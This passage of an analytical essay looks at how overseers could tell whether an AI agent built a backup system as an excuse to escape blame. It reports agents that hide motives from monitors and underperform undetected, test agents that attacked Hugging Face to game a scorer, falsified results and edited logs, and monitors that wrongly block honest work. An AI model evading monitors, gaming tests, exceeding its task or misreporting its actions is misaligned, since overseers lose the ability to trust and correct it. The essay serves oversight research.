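Silence about an excuse is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an overseer thinks A and B equally likely, an evasive agent mentions the excuse 25 per cent of the time, and an honest one never does. If the reasoning doesn't mention the excuse, the probability of B falls only from 50 to about 43 per cent. The 25 per cent figure comes from quiz questions, so it is only a rough guide to how often an agent would admit to planning an excuse. A mention is much stronger evidence for B, but an honest agent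 that understood the but-for test might also mention the excuse, perhaps to warn its supervisors, so the overseer has to check whether the agent treated the excuse as a reason for the standby.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. An overseer can look for this in an agent's records. If the agent cites crashes as its reason for backing up disconnection orders, but dismisses equally frequent crashes as too rare to matter for reconnection orders, at least one of those explanations is doubtful.

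Researchers can also test whether an answer depends on the model's reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what matters from the text. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor. For engineered excuses, omission is the greater problem. The agent in case 4, which would have built the standby for reliability alone or for the excuse alone, could write truthfully about the outages and leave out its other reason.

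### A newer model that reveals less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease". The trade news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on the measure of control, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol.

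According to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI measured monitorability both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The risk could still apply to the standby, because setting one up may need little written planning.

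OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

It is less clear why monitorability fell. Forkast blames an architecture called recurrent depth, which it says makes reasoning less legible. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts mainly worry that other companies will copy and extend the approach until models' reasoning is completely opaque, and are not necessarily worried about its effect on Astra.

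A harm rule could make engineered excuses harder to detect. If overseers penalized every agent whose reasoning mentioned an excuse, and developers trained on those verdicts, agents might learn to keep building excuses without mentioning them. Written reasoning is better evidence when developers do not also use it as a training target.

### Motives in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

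The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI analysis agents do most of the reading. To study motive, the analysis agents labelled every reason they found in the reasoning of each of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

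| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the benchmark's automatic scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

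The analysis agents also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 per cent it was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 per cent to find solutions or other agents' records, although METR notes that these two were often hard to tell apart. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, so that agents could cheat, and less at stealing answers. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped only to find something useful. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued.

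The agents' beliefs about the scorer matter to a purpose test. They thought it would read their transcripts and reject any result obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to make cheating look legitimate. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. An investigator who looked only at the real scoring system would have found no reason for the disguise. Likewise, an overseer who wants to know why an agent added a standby has to find out which test the agent thought its overseers used.

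METR was much more certain about who acted than about why. Its analysis agents traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. But METR had no time to check the motive labels carefully, and they covered only agents that joined in a single hour. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

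Redwood's account, Greenblatt's post of the same name (2026), summarizes the joint report, so it is not separate confirmation. It gives the same leading motive and agrees that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is compatible with this, describing the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be.

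The accounts differ mainly in scope. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and called it as much an alignment failure as a security failure. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. An agent that wrote about helping its peers may therefore have been following a trained habit and explaining it in whatever terms came naturally.

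The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, a process that could take weeks or months. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft EU code called for "root cause analysis" of incidents before the EU had described how to do one.

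### Seven hundred participants

If the attack would have gone much the same without any single one of the 700 agents, the but-for test excuses each of them. It might excuse even the few agents whose discoveries the others relied on. METR found that agents sometimes hit on the same idea independently, so another agent might have made the same discovery.

These numbers do not show that anyone arranged the crowd as an excuse. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to run its tests, and the ones that found the message board used it to pool their work. None of the reasons in the table is about spreading blame, though this is weak evidence because none of METR's 12 searches of the full set of transcripts looked for that motive. However, after a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages so that others could verify who wrote them.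 Agents that wanted to hide in a crowd would have had little reason to make their messages easier to attribute.

Some agents used the crowd as an excuse once it was there. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That reasoning resembles Viktor Bout's excuse more than it resembles version B, where the agent created its own substitute.

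### Scoring signs of intention

A model's reasoning shows its motives only if the model reveals them there, so legal scholars have proposed inferring intention from behaviour. Gervais and Nay report two experiments on AI agents. One tested whether an agent keeps pursuing a coherent goal as one failure leads to another, and the other tested whether agents develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They treat such persistence and inventiveness as legally relevant, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work, and so has a commercial interest in how the law treats them.

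Persistence shows that an agent has a goal, but not which one. If the contractor's first system failed, the agents in versions A and B would both look for another. Persistence helps identify the goal when an obstacle affects only one of the possible goals. Suppose the supplier replaces its servers and orders stop going missing. If the agent then spends more effort on keeping its standby than reliability can justify, the overseer has reason to suspect another goal. A score that measured only how hard the agent tried would not show this.

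Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a broader framework for courts to use after a harm. It treats three observable features of an AI system as proxies for legal concepts: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for reasonable care. A graph then connects the system to the people and organizations around it, so that a court can divide culpability among developers, deployers and users without treating the system as a legal person.

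Mukherjee and Chang's leading example is a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general instruction and the agents cannot be sued, so each possible defendant has an excuse. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the system's autonomy shields the humans behind it from liability. Their graph would help an overseer of the standby establish who set it up, who configured the contractor's system and who could have switched it off.

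The three proxies roughly correspond to tests of purpose, foreseeability and reasonable care. Only the proxy for intent could reliably separate versions A and B, and applying it still requires evidence of the agent's goal.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes uncover a reason that a model's text omits by examining its internal representations, the patterns of activity it computes as it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer. The model's written working looked like ordinary arithmetic, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggested answer and chosen an intermediate figure that led to it. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

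Finding that the model represented the but-for test while it was deciding would not be enough to show why it chose the standby, because an honest agent that knew the rule might represent the test too. A more informative experiment would suppress that representation and check whether the agent still chose the standby. This would apply the excuse-removal test inside the model, without giving the agent a new sentence about responsibility that it could recognize as a test. The experiment would still need the same controls as one that changes the rule, and a separate run that suppresses the agent's concern with outages to catch case 4.

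All of this requires access to the model itself. METR could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the July incident because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with only text to work from. A developer could keep a dangerous model out of ordinary use and still let approved investigators examine a secured copy.

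### Records that would separate A from B

The most useful records for the standby are those that the agent did not write or could not later change.

| Record | Points to version A | Points to version B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs from before the decision | Crashes and missing orders | No failures | Does not help if an evasive agent's servers also crashed |
| Documents the agent opened, with times | Outage reports just before it added the standby | The harm rule just before | A careful agent might read both |
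| Alternatives the agent considered | No sign that it knew of a design without the excuse | It rejected such a design for no engineering reason | The agent may not write them down |
| Written reasoning | It weighs missing orders | It counts the excuse as a benefit | The agent may leave out a reason |

The alternatives an agent considered are especially informative about its purpose. Suppose its notes show that it examined the backup design that stands down after a reported refusal, found that it required the same resources and protected equally well against crashes, and rejected it. Reliability cannot explain that choice. An overseer could require agents to record the options they compare before adding any backup, which would be little extra work for an honest agent.

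Descriptions that an agent writes for others deserve less trust. In the July incident, one agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that summarized the incident did not clearly explain that the label was deceptive, so an AI reviewer can repeat another agent's misleading account. An overseer should check an agent's explanation against server logs and costs before relying on it.

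Like the badges of fraud, timing can be evidence of purpose. It can show whether the standby came after an outage or after the system read the rule, but only if the log records when each action happened. METR's transcripts did not, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as dates in command output. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, which could reverse the order of two events on the same day.

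Even complete records may leave some cases unresolved. The evidence would fit both A and B if the servers had crashed and the agent had read the outage reports and the rule but mentioned only missing orders in its reasoning. An overseer could then require a safer design but would have no good basis for accusing the agent of evasion.

Version C is easier to condemn because erasing the record of who sent an order has no engineering benefit for the overseer to weigh. The erasure is also evidence about the agent's purpose, since an agent with an honest standby has little reason to hide when it acted.

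The overseer still has to prove that the agent erased the record. Most of METR's transcripts had small gaps, many of which the investigators attributed to system resets. But at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests. In other cases agents edited logs they could reach, but a separate system had recorded the transcripts METR read, so the edits did not affect them. A supplier that kept its sending records in a similar separate system could still identify who sent the disconnection order, and would also have evidence that the agent had tried to hide it.

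## How many honest designs a rule would penalize

An overseer with good records and a few experiments might build a test that usually classifies a backup correctly, but most of the backups it flags as engineered excuses could still be honest. Honest backups probably far outnumber engineered excuses, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives.

### Why most flags would be wrong

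Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 10,000 redundant designs are engineered excuses, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the excuses but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. The test would flag 45 excuses and about 498 honest designs, so only about 8 per cent of the designs it flags would be excuses.

The false-positive rate must fall to about 0.45 per cent for half of the flags to be right. Catching more excuses would hardly help. If a test caught all 50 but still flagged 5 per cent of honest designs, 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

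Nobody has measured how common engineered excuses are, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Excuses per 10,000 designs | Excuses flagged | Honest designs flagged | Share of flags that are right | False-positive rate at which half would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 0.045% |
| 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% | 0.45% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 22.5% |

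An overseer can make flags more reliable by focusing on designs where excuses should be more common, such as backups for servers that have never failed. But a rule that deters evasion also makes excuses rarer, so a larger share of the designs it flags will be honest.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tools that courts use to flag people as "high-risk" for rare violence. It notes that major validation studies typically report how well a tool ranks people but rarely report what share of its flags are right, which matters more to someone who has been flagged.

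False positives also accumulate when a test runs many times. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that checks each of an agent's calls for leaks, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent per call. It flagged at least one call in 59 per cent of episodes, and 24 per cent of the calls it flagged were real leaks. If the errors had been independent, about 69 per cent of episodes would have had a flag, but the errors clustered. At the same 5 per cent rate, an honest agent that adds 20 backups a year would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false accusation, or somewhat less if the errors cluster.

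### What an honest designer gives up

The failure rate given earlier falls from 1 per cent for one machine to 0.01 per cent for a pair only if the machines fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when both machines fail for the same reason.

If a tenth of each machine's failures have a shared cause, both machines fail together for that reason 0.1 per cent of the time. Their separate failures, at 0.9 per cent each, coincide another 0.008 per cent of the time, for a total of about 0.11 per cent. Out of 10,000 orders, a single machine loses 100 and the pair loses about 11.

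An agent that leaves out the standby for fear of the rule therefore loses another 89 orders a year. At the invented prices used earlier, £20 for a missing order and £300 a year to run the standby, leaving it out costs the supplier a net £1,480 a year. If all 498 honest designers whom the test flags remove their standbys, the loss is about £737,000 a year, or £16,400 for each excuse caught. The rule is worthwhile only if the average excuse does more than £16,400 of damage.

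Fear of the test may also lead designers it would never have flagged to leave out backups. If one in ten of them left one out, the added cost would be nearly £1.4 million. Where a backup protects a life, such as a second power supply for a ventilator, the harm is 89 more failures in 10,000 rather than a financial loss.

If moving the standby to another company cut the share of failures that affect both systems from 10 to 2 per cent, the pair would lose about 3 orders in 10,000 instead of 11. But a test that treats another company's involvement as suspicious would flag the better design.

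Redundancy does not always make a system safer. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that more guards could mean less security. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note that recommends his paper, puts common-mode problems first among his three reasons. An added component can bring in a fault that defeats the whole system, as when a new guard is working for the thieves. The other two reasons are social shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the rest, and overcompensation, where people who feel protected take more risks.

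Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it affects real systems.

In the example, the standby would do more harm than good if it had more than about a 0.9 per cent chance of introducing a fault that stopped both machines. So a rule does no harm by deterring some backups. Agents may also add backups that nobody needs. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) is a benchmark for this in coding, such as repeating a test when the evidence doesn't call for it. Such backups are wasteful but honest, and a test that took the absence of crashes as proof of evasion would flag them.

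### Error rates in existing monitors

Researchers have measured false positives in monitors that judge AI agents. None of these monitors is designed to detect engineered excuses, but some do similar tasks. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to judge from the user's request and the agent's actions whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested it on two collections of agent sessions, AgentDojo and AgentDrift. Attackers had hijacked some of the sessions with planted instructions.

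*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is even closer to versions A and B. It pairs action sequences in which an agent performs the same task with and without a hidden unethical aim, and a monitor sees only the steps before anything openly unethical happens. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell which of an agent's decisions warranted disclosure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check that blocks its coding agent from taking dangerous actions the user did not authorize.

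The last column of the table applies each monitor's error rates to the example of 50 excuses in 10,000 designs.

| Monitor and test | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Share of flags right in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck using Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| AlignmentCheck using Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck using Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 1.4% |
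| Gemma3-27B, hidden aims in PreAct-Bench | 86.1% | About 14% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, disclosure, benchmark with fewest false alarms | 76% | 22% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, disclosure, benchmark with most false alarms | 94% | 84% | 0.6% |
| Claude Code's two-stage check | 83% | 0.4% | 51% |

The second and third rows describe the same monitor on the same model, but its false-positive rate is eight times higher on one collection than on the other. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on one supplier's backups will hold for another's.

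Part of the difference may come from honest sessions that resemble attacks, which AgentDrift includes on purpose. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary honest sessions but 38.7 per cent of these look-alikes. An average rate can hide this gap. If 1,000 of the honest designs in the example look like excuses, a test that flags 30 per cent of them and 2.2 per cent of the others would still flag only about 5 per cent overall. But 300 of its 497 false positives would be look-alikes, which may include the carefully separated standbys.

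A test that considers only wiring cannot catch an excuse without also flagging every honest design with the same wiring, however the test is adjusted. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some fraction of harmless cases get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything must flag at least that fraction of harmless cases. Suppose 3 per cent of honest standbys have version B's exact wiring. A test that catches version B must then flag all of them, about 299 designs. Even if it caught all 50 excuses and made no other mistakes, only 14 per cent of its flags would be correct.

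Monitors can avoid false positives by missing more bad cases. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4's flags were all correct, but it missed 31 per cent of the unethical sequences. Even if 8 per cent of cases were bad, none of the seven models compared would both miss at most 25 per cent of them and be right at least 70 per cent of the time when it flagged a case. A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence of a very low false-positive rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.45 per cent, an overseer would have to test about 660 designs known to be honest and get no false flags. It would be hard to find that many designs whose makers' motives were beyond doubt.

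Rates well below 0.45 per cent are possible for some tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first filters against dangerous content raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic. A test for excuses with that false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 5 honest designs in the example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of runs, and many of those alerts were deliberate tests by staff.

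These figures are only somewhat encouraging, because the content filters detect something present in the conversation itself, while versions A and B can differ only in the agent's reason. Low alert rates also don't show how much a monitor misses. Anthropic measured its coding check's 0.4 per cent rate on its employees' ordinary work, and estimated the miss rate from only 52 dangerous actions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the check wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of harmless actions and missed 81 per cent of excessive ones. That account is second-hand, but it suggests error rates rise sharply when authorization is unclear.

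A count of harms prevented can leave out wrongful refusals. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), two ways of running a reviewer on the same small model both blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but one allowed 71 of 80 lawful requests and the other only 10. The stricter one blocked 58 of the forbidden requests by failing to produce a usable decision, not by judging them correctly.

### A screen, then an inquiry into purpose

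A rule could reduce the error by first checking whether a design would prevent overseers from holding anyone responsible for a harm, which is easier to determine than the design's purpose. Only designs that would do so would face an inquiry into purpose.

Claude Code's check works in two stages. A fast filter that errs towards blocking wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower review of the flagged actions cuts this to 0.4 per cent. In the example, about 5 per cent of the designs flagged by the first stage alone would be excuses, compared with about 51 per cent after both stages. But the review also raises the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent, so the two stages would let through 8 or 9 of the 50 excuses instead of 3.

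Claude Code's second stage reads the same input as the first, but reasons about it before deciding. More careful reasoning would not be enough for backups, because every version A standby has the same wiring as version B's and so fails the screen. An inquiry that looked only at the wiring would repeat the mistake, so the inquiry needs evidence that the screen did not use. It should start from what the agent did, because an agent can leave its motive out of its written reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the transcript before Claude Code's check reads it, so that the agent cannot persuade the check to make a bad decision. The check performed worse when it was given those messages and the tools' output.

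An evasive agent could try to pass the screen by keeping a perfect record of who sent each order, which leaves the but-for excuse intact. The screen must therefore use the overseers' definition of cause. The agent could also split the arrangement into changes that each look harmless. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related problem with agents that work for long periods. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs after internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had missed.

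The burden on honest engineers is having to answer an inquiry. At Claude Code's rates, about 890 designs would reach the second stage, about 846 of them honest. Overseers may not have time to review them all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes an earlier experiment in which people could review only 2 per cent of an agent's runs. The same share here would be 200 designs. If the overseer picked those at random from the 890, only about 10 would be excuses.

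### A safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalize a design that meets stated conditions. A harm rule could offer one to agents that declare a standby before switching it on and keep a record, outside their control, of which system sends each order.

If nine in ten honest designers used it and no evasive ones did, the overseer would have to test only 995 honest designs and 50 excuses. Of the designs the same test flagged, 47 per cent would then be excuses, instead of 8 per cent.

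But the agent in version B could also declare its standby and keep the record. If half of the evasive designers did so, only 31 per cent of the flags outside the safe harbour would be correct, and the safe harbour would protect 25 excuses. The conditions should therefore remove the excuse by requiring the design described earlier, which stands down after a reported refusal. An evasive agent that complied would gain nothing, so the overseer wouldn't need to know its motive. The promise should cover only the standby, leaving the agent responsible for the orders it sends.

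Agents could still declare hundreds of backups so that nobody reads the declarations, or change a backup after declaring it. The record should therefore include later changes, and any change to the conditions under which a backup stands down should require a new declaration.

Exemptions also tend to widen when the people who benefit from them write them. Claude Code's default exceptions are narrow. One, for example, covers installing packages a project has already declared. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written their own rules letting commands run without approval. Five per cent of users had allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad. The company now ignores the broadest rules while its automated check is running. An agent should likewise have no say in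 what its safe harbour covers.

Keeping the record costs honest engineers money and takes some time, and the delay matters most when servers are already failing. A safe harbour could let an agent switch on a standby in an emergency and declare it within a day. The safe harbour also favours familiar designs, because an unusual but better backup may not meet its conditions.

### Approval by a human

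The rule could instead require approval from the agent's principal, the person or organization it works for. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

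Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so a supplier's staff might be more careful. If the staff did no better than the testers, they would approve about 43 of the 50 excuses.

An evasive agent could bury its request for approval among routine ones, or ask for permission to "improve reliability" without mentioning responsibility. Approval would then make matters worse, because the agent could blame the person who signed. That excuse may work, since people in Carro and Lagnado's study saw a person who acted on an AI system's instruction as more of a cause than the system. Claude Code's check has trouble judging what a user has approved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said covered the action.

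People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A supplier should therefore ask its staff to approve a whole backup design once, with a plain statement of whom it could hold responsible if something went wrong. Honest engineers would have to wait for an answer, and reviewing 10,000 designs for ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

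### A burden that grows with the harm

Overseers could ask for little justification for a backup that can do little damage, and much more for one that could help cut off a ventilator. Claude Code has similar tiers. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, where users can review the changes, while riskier actions go to the automated check.

The base-rate calculation gives a rough threshold. If 8 per cent of flagged standbys are engineered excuses, removing them all does more good than harm only when an engineered excuse does at least 11 times as much damage as the loss of an honest standby. A standby for meter readings would rarely reach that threshold, but one for disconnection orders might.

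Higher stakes do not always strengthen the case for removal, because they often make honest redundancy more valuable too. If the damage from an excuse and the value of the backup both rise tenfold, their ratio stays the same. At higher stakes, the rule should therefore require better records and a closer look at alternative designs before it requires removing the backup. Otherwise it would discourage backups most strongly in systems where a failure could kill someone and where engineers would already have the most paperwork.

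An evasive agent could split one dangerous arrangement into many small ones, each below the threshold, so overseers should add up the harm across all the backups an agent controls. It could also act early, as the agent in the earlier example did when it set up its standby in January, before any ventilator patient had moved in. The supplier would need to reassess the standby whenever a household was added to its register of customers who depend on medical equipment.
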